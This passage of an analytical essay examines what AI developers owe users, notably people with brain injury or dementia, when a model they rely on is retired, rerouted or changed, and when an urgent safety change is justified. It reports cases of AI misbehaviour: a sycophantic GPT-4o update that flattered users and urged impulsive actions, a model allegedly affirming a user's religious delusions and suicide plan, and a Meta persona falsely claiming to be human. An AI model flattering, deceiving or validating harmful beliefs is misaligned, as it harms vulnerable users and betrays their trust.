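Researchers would also have to know which model answered each request. Naito limited his study to 48 hours partly because OpenAI was changing GPT-5's instructions without public documentation, so later reactions might have concerned a different system. If requests were routed between models, a participant could believe she was using the old model while another answered. Only the developer has reliable records of which model answered, and it could share them with the participants' consent.

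The study would not need a huge sample. If 10% of people who keep the old model lose the ability to do an important task over the period, compared with 30% of those moved to the new one, about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller effect, or comparing people with dementia to people with brain injury, would take many more participants.

Timing is the main practical difficulty. With a two-week baseline like NeuroPage's, a month's notice leaves about two weeks to find participants, and the 15 days' notice for GPT-4o left almost no time. Researchers would need to set up a standing panel, like the one described earlier, before the developer announces the next retirement.

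## Why would a developer owe anything to users who depend on a model?

A change can harm someone without wronging her. A café that closes may upset its regulars, but it doesn't usually owe them a replacement. Philosophers have suggested at least four reasons why Maria's case might be different. The developer may have invited her to rely on the model, or she may be so vulnerable to the developer's decisions that the developer has to protect her. The model may have become part of her mind, or its withdrawal may take away something she built.

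The first two reasons are the most convincing, and they work best together. What they support depends on which of three obligations is in question:

- **To warn.** The developer says what will change and when, early and plainly enough for the user to act on it.
- **To help with transition.** The developer gives practical help, such as a trial period with both models or a person to call.
- **To keep the behavior available.** The developer goes on offering what the user depends on, through the old model or a new one that does the same job for her.

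### Induced reliance

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked what people owe to those whose expectations they have raised. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces his rule against manipulation, which forbids getting someone to do something by leading her to expect a return that you don't intend to give, if you can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss. Developers probably seldom break this rule, because a company would have to get people to adopt a model by leading them to expect that it will stay available, while already intending to withdraw it.

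Two more of Scanlon's principles concern false expectations. The first requires people to take care not to create reasonable but false expectations when others are likely to rely on them and suffer significant loss. The second requires anyone who has created such an expectation, deliberately or through negligence, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a warning or compensation can be enough. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) explains that only Principle F, his principle about promises, requires a person to do what the other expects.

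Applied to AI, the argument has three premises. The developer leads users to expect that the assistant will keep helping them as it does now. Some of those users will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't. The developer has good reason to believe both of these things. The conclusion is that the developer must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because a company can encourage trust in an assistant without suggesting that any one model will last. OpenAI encourages people to rely on ChatGPT, and the #keep4o community complains in a press release that "OpenAI spent millions teaching us to trust this model". But OpenAI has replaced its models so often that a regular user could hardly expect to keep one, and Scanlon's principle of care covers only reasonable expectations.

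This objection works against most users but less well against Maria. What she can reasonably expect depends on what she can know. If she doesn't remember earlier changes, and has used the same patient assistant every morning she can recall, she has no reason to expect a different one tomorrow. The developer has good reason to believe that some of its users are in her position.

*Scanlon on Promising* argues that any attempt to explain why breaking a promise is wrong by appealing to the expectations the promise creates ends in a logical impasse. That may be a serious problem for Principle F, but the duty to warn or compensate still holds because it doesn't depend on any theory of promises.

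A developer can meet this duty to most users by publishing a notice, but only because the notice lets them avoid the loss. If Maria forgets the notice, she suffers the loss anyway, and refunding her subscription won't get her mail opened. The same principle therefore requires the developer to give her practical help.

### Vulnerability

Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, argues that our responsibilities extend well beyond the people we have made promises to or signed contracts with. On his theory, if your choices can seriously affect someone's interests, you have a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility grows with the effect you can have. *Professional Responsibilities*, a blog post about the theory, applies it to doctors, lawyers and teachers, who have strong duties to help their clients and avoid harming them.

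The argument that the developer owes Maria something is that her mornings depend heavily on its choices and it is well placed to prevent the harm. Wu makes the related point that providers have the power to decide when to change a model, while users bear the effects. Large organizations can often protect themselves through contracts and technical staff, but individuals usually can't.

Who is best placed to help depends on the task. Only the developer can postpone a model's retirement or test the next model before release. Maria's sister knows which parts of the routine matter most, and a therapist can retrain her better than a software company can. Goodin extends his reasoning to state welfare services, so a health service might owe Maria the retraining, and the developer might owe her enough time to finish it before retiring the model.

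The comparison with doctors also suggests a limit. A doctor may retire, but she should first tell her patients and help them find someone else. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating developers somewhat like fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in another's interest. A developer that materially changes a system would owe users an explanation early enough for them to decide whether to keep using it. The paper applies this duty whether or not the user's bond with the system is emotional, so it would cover Maria's practical reliance.

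Goodin's critics hold that special duties have to be voluntary. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that by promising "we voluntarily incur obligations". If dependence alone could create a duty, anyone could impose one on a stranger by coming to need him. A company that never agreed to look after Maria might fairly ask why it is responsible for her need.

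The best answer is that the company, unlike a stranger, offers the assistant to the public, encourages daily use and decides when to withdraw it. But this answer depends partly on the first argument, about induced reliance. The company has a duty to Maria because it led her to rely on the assistant, and her vulnerability makes that duty greater than its duty to most customers.

Another worry is that nearly everyone is vulnerable to some company's decisions. Schroeder and Gefenas argue that vulnerability requires both an outside danger and an inability to protect oneself. A programmer whose favorite model disappears faces the danger but can test the alternatives, whereas Maria can't. This definition narrows the duty without limiting it to AI. A supermarket that rearranges its shelves may also owe something to a customer with dementia, though an employee can solve that problem by helping her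 find what she needs.

### The extended mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of its user's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, they concluded that its contents can count as his beliefs. The Prindle Institute compares such a tool to a motor mounted outside a car, which is still the car's motor.

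Clark and Chalmers gave several conditions, though they were unsure whether the last one below was necessary.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably available | He always has it with him | It is usually there, but an outage, a usage limit or a retirement can interrupt access |
| Easy to access | He opens it and reads | She speaks |
| Trusted automatically | He believes what he reads | She does the step it gives her |
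| Endorsed in the past | He wrote the entries himself | The model composes each reply afresh |

The stored fact that Maria's sister handles the bank probably meets all four conditions while Maria has access to it. The model's way of replying clearly meets only the second and third. Oddly, the availability condition also implies that the more often a developer withdraws its models, the less it would owe users, because each model would count less as part of a user's mind.

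Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, draw a moral conclusion from a stricter version of the theory. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is personal assault.
2. External objects can partly constitute those faculties, if the person has integrated them into her thinking in the right way.
3. Intentionally compromising such an object is therefore plausibly personal assault.

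Chalmers has made the same point about smartphones. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes him as writing that, if a phone is part of him, "interfering with the phone is interfering with my person".

Carter and Palermos count an object as integrated only if it and the user continuously affect each other. Using pen and paper to solve a hard math problem qualifies, but looking up a stored phone number doesn't, because the influence runs one way. Maria's conversations arguably pass, since what she says shapes each reply and the reply shapes what she does and says next. But a scheduled medicine reminder would fail, even for the woman with Down syndrome who acted on all 270 of hers. The test measures how closely a person and a tool interact, which may have little to do with how badly the person needs the tool.

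They also compare two people whose laptops a hacker has disabled. One has a new laptop, while the other has spent years arranging folders, shortcuts and settings to suit how he works. In their view, only the second person has been assaulted. By the same reasoning, a developer would owe more to someone who had used a model for a year than to someone who had tried it for a week.

Carter and Palermos answer the objection that a gadget, unlike a body part, can be replaced. They say a good enough bionic limb would also be replaceable, yet destroying one would still be worse than property damage. They concede that most people can now restore a broken laptop from a backup within hours. But Maria can't back up a model that runs on the developer's servers. Carter and Palermos point out that integrating a device changes the user's brain, and predict that restoring future devices could require "technotherapy"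 as long and distressing as physical therapy after an accident.

According to *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026), the lasting change happens mainly in the person. The AI's weights are the same for every user, and only stored material, such as memories and past conversations, is personal. A developer could transfer all of Maria's stored material to a new model and still leave her with habits that don't suit it.

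The shared weights also create a serious problem for the extended mind argument. If the model is part of Maria's mind, it is also part of many other people's minds. Any of them could object to a change that others need, so the developer could never update the model.

Critics such as Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert reject the theory itself. Adams and Aizawa argue that a tool can affect someone's thinking constantly without being part of it. Rupert holds that thinking can depend heavily on tools that remain outside the mind. Either view can fully explain why Maria struggles after an update.

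Intent is a further difficulty. Carter and Palermos define assault as intentional harm, and a developer that retires a model to save computing power doesn't aim to hurt anyone. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that a provider's well-intentioned change can still harm users. Ruiz Rivera's *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* examines whether the theory fits our ethical and legal judgments about such objects. It seems to fit them poorly here, since few people would call a model update an assault, even if they thought it was wrong.

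Carter and Palermos claim only that the idea deserves serious consideration. They also point out that technology supports the independence of some people with dementia or brain damage to a degree that others can hardly appreciate. Even if the theory is false and the technology was never part of such a person's mind, removing it would seriously harm her, as removing a brain implant would.

### Dispossession

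*Deprecation as dispossession*, a 2026 preprint by Luo and Chen Ying Claude, describes the loss of a model as a taking. As Wu summarizes it, discontinuing a model can disrupt established relationships and patterns of use, and existing legal and ethical frameworks don't adequately address these losses.

One could argue that a developer owes users something because of the work they put in. A user learns how the model behaves and builds a routine that is valuable to her and works only with that model. The developer then ends that routine without her agreement. On this argument, it is wrong to take something valuable from people without their agreement or compensation.

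*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes a user who spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he tried to move the companion to another platform and ended up with what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". His loss was emotional, and this is only one person's case, but it illustrates how someone can keep the text of a persona and still lose what made it valuable.

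The obvious objection is that retiring a model takes nothing from Maria that she owned. She paid for access to a service, and the developer always owned the weights. Her stored memories and conversations may be hers in some sense, but she typically keeps them when a model is retired.

A tenant doesn't own her apartment either, yet a landlord who changed the locks while she was out would wrong her. The comparison is useful because tenants usually have a claim to notice and time to move, but much less often a claim to stay forever. It is imperfect because the tenant has a lease, while Maria probably accepted terms that let the developer change the service. Her routine also consists partly of habits, which no one can return to her or buy from her. Dispossession describes her loss well, but it doesn't show why the developer must prevent that loss unless it is combined with one of the other arguments.

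### The case for no special duty

A skeptic can accept that Maria suffers a real loss and still deny that the developer owes her anything. It made no promise and didn't sell the product as a memory aid. She chose a general-purpose service that changes often, much as someone might rely on a friendly shop assistant who could leave at any time.

Without a promise, users have no claim under Principle F, but Scanlon's principles about carelessness still apply. Once the company knows how people use its product, how it marketed the product matters less. A shop that learns that some customers use its stepladders as walking frames should probably tell those customers before it changes the design, even though it had no duty to design the stepladders for that use.

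A stronger objection is that computing power and staff time spent on an old model can't be used for something else, and the people who lose out may also have impairments. For example, they might benefit from a newer model that makes fewer mistakes about medicines. This objection applies mainly to keeping old behavior available for long periods, and hardly at all to giving users a plain notice.

The duty might also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If every disabled user created an expensive obligation, a firm might state in its terms that nobody should rely on the assistant for daily tasks, or train the model to refuse to act as a memory aid. Disability law may forbid some of this, but a firm could make its product less useful to Maria without mentioning disability.

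A developer has less reason to exclude disabled users if its duties don't depend on how many it has. If it must give every user a clear notice and a trial period with both the old and new models, it saves nothing by turning a disabled user away. A duty to keep a model running for named individuals would give it a reason to exclude people, because each additional person could prolong the expense.

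### Which obligations the arguments support

| Argument | Warn | Help with transition | Keep the behavior available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced reliance | Yes | Yes, if a warning alone would not prevent the loss | Only if the developer gave an assurance |
| Vulnerability | Yes | Yes, for help that the developer is best placed to give | Only while nothing else would prevent serious harm |
| Extended mind | Yes | Yes | Yes in principle, unless the user consents to the change |
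| Dispossession | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if nothing could replace what the user built |

Each of the four arguments supports a warning, so a developer that accepts only one of them still has to warn users. A warning also matters for users who have lost no practical ability. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* cites a study of an AI companion's users, which found that the share of posts about mental health in their online community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update changed the companion's behavior. The figure doesn't show how much of the rise an announcement would have prevented.

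Help with transition has almost as much support, but it is harder to say how much is enough, because two weeks might be plenty for one person and too short to help another. If the aim is to prevent Maria's loss, the developer should help until she can do her important tasks again or until someone better placed to help takes over.

The extended mind argument gives the most direct support for keeping the behavior available, but its premises are the most doubtful. The argument from vulnerability is more believable, but it only supports keeping the behavior available temporarily. If Maria can't manage without the old model and no replacement works, the developer should delay the change for her where it reasonably can. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a paper on mental health applications, suggests that some ongoing access may be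 better than even a well-planned discontinuation.

Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, considers a broader basis for continued access. Access to a technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people need it to take a meaningful part in society. Generative AI may be following that path. But such a right would be a right to some adequate assistant. Maria would still need to show that an assistant that gives her four steps at once isn't adequate for her.

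A developer could also take on the strongest obligation voluntarily. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that these interactions involve three parties, the user, the companion and the developer. If trust breaks down, the user can't repair it by talking to the companion, because the companion didn't make the change that damaged it. Lange discusses "continuity assurance" as one principle that could make up for this. If a developer assured Maria that her assistant would keep giving her one step at a time, Principle F would require the developer to keep its word.

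No developer could make such a promise unconditionally. In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, and Anthropic disabled them for all users, according to Fortune (2026). Its less powerful models stayed available. A developer might also have to remove a behavior because it is unsafe. A realistic promise would therefore include its exceptions and what the user will get if one applies.

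### What a developer's knowledge changes

Scanlon's rule against manipulation applies only if the loss is foreseeable, and his principles about carelessness require good reason to believe that it will happen. A developer that had never heard of anyone depending on a model could plead ignorance, but the largest companies can no longer do so believably. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that retiring models has downsides, partly because they are "becoming closely integrated into our users' lives". Duchesne and Xu addressed their survey of disabled GPT-4o users to OpenAI.

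This general knowledge is enough to support measures for everyone, such as plain notices and tests with cognitively impaired people. To help individuals, a developer has to know who needs help. Suppose Maria once mentioned her brain injury to ChatGPT, which saved the fact in its memory. The information is on OpenAI's servers, but perhaps no employee has ever seen it. If the company searched users' memories for signs of disability, it would be using health information for a purpose those users hadn't agreed to. It could instead ask all users whether they want extra help when the model changes, without asking for a diagnosis.

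Developers should be responsible for what they could learn with reasonable effort, not only for what they already know. Otherwise, they would benefit from not asking. Wu argues that users know things about how a model works in their own lives that general benchmarks and internal evaluations often miss, and that providers should collect this information before making major changes.

A developer's duty to a user can become stronger when the developer learns about her particular case. If Maria's sister tells the developer that Maria has stopped taking her pills since the update, the developer knows of harm to a specific person, rather than just a statistical risk. It should then respond to her case, at least by temporarily restoring the old model if it still runs.

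### Consent and supported decision-making

If Maria freely agreed to change models, she would have much less ground to complain. To agree freely, she would have to understand what would be different and be able to refuse. Clicking to accept terms that permit future changes is very weak consent, because she couldn't have known what those changes would be. *Engagement-Optimized Care* notes that users typically have no meaningful say in updates, no record of what changed, and no way to decline.

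Maria may still be able to decide, because the ability to make a decision varies with the question and the day. She may be unable to compare two models from a written description but able to say which she prefers after using each for a few mornings. Supported decision-making makes use of this variation. A person she trusts explains the choice and helps her remember it and express what she wants, but Maria makes the decision herself, whereas in substituted decision-making someone else makes it for her.

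For a change of model, it could work like this:

1. Long before any change, the developer asks users whether they would like someone else to receive notices too. Maria names her sister, and can remove her at any time.
2. When the developer sets a retirement date, it notifies both of them. The assistant reminds Maria on several mornings, one fact at a time.
3. Maria tries the new model on ordinary mornings, and her sister notes which tasks she finishes.
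4. They look at the notes together. Maria chooses whether to move now, wait until the last day or try something else.
5. She can switch back while the old model still runs, and her sister asks her again a few weeks later.

Maria's sister may, for example, prefer a model that leads Maria to call her less. She should receive the notices but not automatic access to the conversations, where Maria may have dictated worries about her sister. The developer also has an interest, because it saves money when people switch early. An assistant that explains its own replacement could easily make the new model sound better than it is, so people outside the product team should check the wording.

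Some users have nobody to ask for help. A developer could pay an independent disability organization to provide supporters for them, though people who can manage alone should be free to refuse. The developer also shouldn't treat silence as agreement, since people with severe impairments may accept any model they are given. If Maria doesn't answer, the safer default is to leave her with the old model until it is retired, then carry over as much of its behavior as possible to the new one.

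Often the developer will retire the model whatever Maria says, and asking for her consent would then be misleading. The developer should tell her that the model is going and ask only about what she can still decide, such as when to switch and who should help. Since she hasn't agreed to the withdrawal, the developer has to justify it on other grounds, such as the cost of keeping the old model available or the harm it does.

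## What if the behavior a user relies on is unsafe?

The most serious reason to change a model without its users' agreement is that the model is hurting some of them. The developer often can't just remove the harmful behavior, because it may help other people, or the same person on a different day.

Maria's assistant accepts what she tells it. This helps when she asks a question for the third time, since she doesn't have to apologize or explain herself. But suppose she can't find the letter from the bank and says her sister has stolen it. If the assistant accepts this as readily, it might tell her she is right to be suspicious, and she could remain suspicious of her sister even after forgetting the conversation.

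A model's patience and warmth make communicating easier, but excessive agreement, which users may also experience as kindness, can confirm a false belief. The autistic users in Ma and colleagues' study reported both effects. Participants in a study by the American Foundation for the Blind liked that AI psychotherapy was anonymous and always available, but thought some responses could harm people with more complex mental health conditions.

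An assistant can be patient without agreeing. It could suggest that Maria check the kitchen table first, which helps her and doesn't endorse the accusation. The developer should train the model to do this reliably.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, accidentally made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

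Developers train models partly with reward signals, which are scores used to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also found that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, which is a concern for people like Maria who rely on an assistant to remember things.

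OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was right not to wait. The reversal probably disrupted few routines, because people got back the model they had used the week before. An urgent change is much harder on users when the unsafe behavior has been there for months.

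### Two cases involving impaired users

Restoring the earlier version may not have made GPT-4o safe. Michael Lines attempted suicide in late March 2025, about four weeks before the sycophantic update. He sued OpenAI in July 2026, and the allegations in his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, are unproven. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

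Lines suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. He first used ChatGPT for things like meal plans and weightlifting. He alleges that during a manic episode in early 2025 he told GPT-4o he believed he was Jesus Christ, and that it encouraged this belief for weeks. When he worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", it allegedly told him that doubt was "part of the journey". He also alleges that it posed as God and, on the day of his attempt, affirmed his decision instead of directing him to help.

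*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that his lawyers call the case the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's impact on disabled people. The complaint mainly concerns mania, and the lawyers don't attribute the episode to his brain injury. Their estimate that GPT-4o probably responded badly in about 73% of critical mental health conversations is unsound. They base it on a score of 27% on an OpenAI test, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives that score to a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult conversations for the test.

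The complaint also describes an October 30, 2025 exchange in which Lines asked ChatGPT to let him speak with God. ChatGPT allegedly offered to stay with him "spiritually and emotionally" but refused to impersonate a divine being. His lawyers argue from this refusal that OpenAI could have prevented the harm all along. If the exchange is typical, a developer can remove a dangerous behavior and keep much of the model's warmth.

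The other case involved a much simpler falsehood. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025, Reuters) uses chat transcripts and family interviews to describe the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef. Wongbandue had lost mental focus after a stroke in 2017 and had recently gotten lost in his own neighborhood. On Facebook Messenger he talked to "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona that flirted with him, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. On March 25, 2025, he fell while hurrying to catch a train and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

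The chat had opened with a warning that AI generated the messages, but the persona's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the persona's name, near a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. His daughter accepted that the chatbot told him what he wanted to hear, but asked, "why did it have to lie?" Meta could have stopped the persona from claiming to be human without taking the companion away from its users.

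Neither man seems to have used a chatbot as a cognitive prosthesis, and two cases can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Most of them may not have been harmed by ChatGPT, but even a rare failure could affect many people.

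### Did newer models become colder?

Many people who protested against losing GPT-4o called its successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a comparison from March 2026, tested this claim. A clinical psychologist designed 14 conversations, each with ten scripted user messages. Eight were about mental health and six were with an AI companion. The subjects included grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on AI.

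The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. An automated grader scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the models were alike.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
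|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability (accuracy and suitable referrals) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Boundary safety (suitable limits to the relationship) | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

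Empathy hardly changed between the older and newer models. The newer models were better at detecting when a person was in danger, but they were more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, and they were slightly less reliable.

Some differences were much larger at particular moments. When a scripted 17-year-old began disclosing self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the conversation with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini only 7.64. If Maria were choosing between them, GPT-4o might miss that she was in danger, and GPT-5-mini might give her advice about her pills that should come from a doctor.

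GPT-4o's crisis detection also varied about twice as much between conversations as the other model's (a standard deviation of 2.26, against 1.03). The researchers suggest that people remember such a model's best moments and don't notice its failures. That may be right, but they didn't test it on users, and the two models' empathy scores varied by similar amounts.

The study is only weak evidence that newer models are not colder. The researchers instructed every model to "Be warm, helpful, and honest", which could have hidden the difference that users noticed. The average empathy scores were all close to 9, which left little room for the models to differ. The grader belongs to the first author's company, and no human raters checked its scores. The researchers also used the models through the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave differently there than in ChatGPT.

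A review for OpenAI gives the crisis detection result some separate support. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, two different methods suggest that people who kept GPT-4o kept a model that handled emergencies worse. Neither method tested whether a person with a cognitive impairment could follow the newer model's replies.

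### The dispute over routing

Developers defend routing on similar grounds. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, and it cited signs of acute distress as an example of what would trigger a switch to them.

Nick Turley later referred to sensitive and emotional topics, which, as The Decoder pointed out, cover much more than acute distress. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that routing applied to one message at a time. He also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but Maria would have to suspect a switch before she could ask about it.

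Many users objected. One wrote that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their "workflow, context, and risk tolerance", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The Decoder reported complaints from neurodivergent users, who had used ChatGPT to organize their thoughts, and many disabled respondents to Duchesne and Xu's survey also complained.

These users argue that the system mistakes assistive use for unhealthy dependence. OpenAI defines unhealthy reliance fairly narrowly, as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Maria's use is healthy by this definition, because the assistant helps her meet her obligations. But software has to apply it to what she types or dictates. If she talks to the assistant about her worries every morning and says she couldn't manage without it, she may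 look much like someone who has withdrawn from other people.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. To illustrate with invented detection rates, suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases.

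A model can correctly detect distress and still give a reply that the user can't follow. OpenAI published a model answer to a frightened person who believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their mind. The answer calmly rejects the belief, but it lists five grounding exercises, explains how stress affects the brain, suggests several people to contact and ends with a question. Someone with Maria's memory problems might lose track before reaching the mention of a crisis line. A safety reply should keep the format she relies on and start with the one thing she most needs to do.

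Narrower triggers would reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that focuses on suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and aims to avoid overreacting in ordinary conversations. ChatGPT can also draw on short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. The approach is promising, though the announcement doesn't mention routing or give separate results for disabled users.

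### Could a user choose to accept the risk?

A paying user asked in a forum post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, whether OpenAI planned to let people opt out of routing or lock a chat to one model. A developer could offer these options to users who sign a waiver accepting the risk of harm.

The case for allowing the lock is that adults may take many risks, such as climbing mountains or ignoring a doctor's advice, without proving that the choice is wise. A developer that offered the lock to everyone except people with certain diagnoses would deny disabled adults a choice that others have, and would give them a reason to hide a diagnosis that might help the assistant respond well.

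However, a person who signs a waiver while well can be harmed later, after becoming ill. According to his lawyers, Lines was managing his condition in 2024, seeing clinicians and reading medical literature about it. He could probably have understood a waiver then, but it would still have applied in March 2025, when he allegedly believed that he was talking to Jesus and was in no position to withdraw it.

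Maria's judgment may be perfectly good, but if she forgets that she signed the waiver, she can't change her mind about it. A waiver that expired after three months, and that her sister read through with her before each renewal, would respect her choice better than a permanent one.

A narrower waiver would reduce the disagreement. Maria wants single steps and a steady manner, but she doesn't want the assistant to miss an emergency. A developer could let any adult lock those features and turn off routing for ordinary emotional topics, without asking about a diagnosis, while keeping protections against acute danger for everyone. Disabled users would then have the same choices as other adults. Users could also record in advance how they want the assistant to respond if they become unwell.

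With a special access form, people could apply to keep an older model or a locked setting, perhaps with a clinician's support. This would limit a riskier model to people who need it and give the developer a way to contact them. But filling in a form takes planning, which can be hard for cognitively impaired users, and a clinician may not be available in time. Wongbandue's wife had booked him a dementia screening, and the first available appointment was three months away. The form should ask what the person can't do without the model, and make a diagnosis optional.

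OpenAI has already built a version of the trusted contact, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can name another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a brief alert that includes none of the conversation. The user can remove the contact at any time.

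This feature preserves the user's choice and doesn't require a change of model. But it covers only self-harm, so it would not have alerted Wongbandue's family to his plan to visit a woman who didn't exist. His family did find out about the trip and still couldn't stop him. A trusted contact can add protection, but the model itself still has to be safe.

### A rule for urgent changes

When a developer discovers that a behavior is dangerous, it has to decide whether to change it at once or give notice first. It should therefore compare the harm that would occur during the notice period with the harm of a sudden change. It can do so by answering four questions:

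1. How severe is the harm? A risk of death or lasting injury can justify a change within hours, while mildly annoying flattery can't.
2. How probable is it among the people who use the model? The developer should also estimate how many users would lose an important ability if the change came without warning.
3. Is there a narrower fix? New instructions, a block on one behavior or a return to an earlier version may prevent the harm without removing the whole model.
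4. What support will users get afterwards? The developer should decide this before it acts, even if it can't finish preparing the help in time.

Suppose 100,000 people use an old model, and the developer would normally give them 30 days' notice before withdrawing it. The developer estimates that the model would cause life-threatening harm to two of them in that time. Withdrawing it immediately would leave 300 others unable to do an important task for several weeks. The developer should probably withdraw the model at once, and then owes those 300 people prompt help. But if a new instruction to the model would prevent the harm to both people, the developer should add it immediately and give everyone the full 30 days.

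The developer often won't know how likely the harm is. If the harm could be death, the developer shouldn't wait for precise figures, but it can start with a temporary restriction and narrow it as it learns more. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it changed the system instructions first and restored the earlier model the next day. Meta wouldn't have needed to give notice before blocking its persona's claims to be human, since users have little legitimate need for that lie.

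The rule would not have excused the short notice before GPT-4o's final retirement, because OpenAI did not cite danger as a reason and some business customers kept the model longer. A developer that calls a withdrawal urgent should be able to explain why it is urgent for some customers but not for others.

After an urgent change, the developer should give Maria the transition help it had no time to give beforehand, and check a month later whether she can still do her important tasks. It should also set a date to review the restriction. An emergency filter that wrongly flags Maria's ordinary worries as a crisis may be excusable for a week, but the developer should fix it before she gives up on the assistant.

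## What do medical device rules require before software changes?

The maker of a medical device has to assess the risks of each software change, test it and record it, and needs a regulator's permission before releasing some changes. The developer of a general assistant decides for itself how much to test an update and whether to announce it. The medical device rules would give Maria much of the protection she lacks, but they cover only products that their makers intend for a medical purpose. They usually don't cover ChatGPT, even when a person with a brain injury uses it as a cognitive prosthesis.

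### When software is a medical device

U.S. law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. The definition covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" and those intended to treat or prevent disease or to affect how the body works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the company sells it, so Maria's own purpose in using ChatGPT doesn't make it a device.

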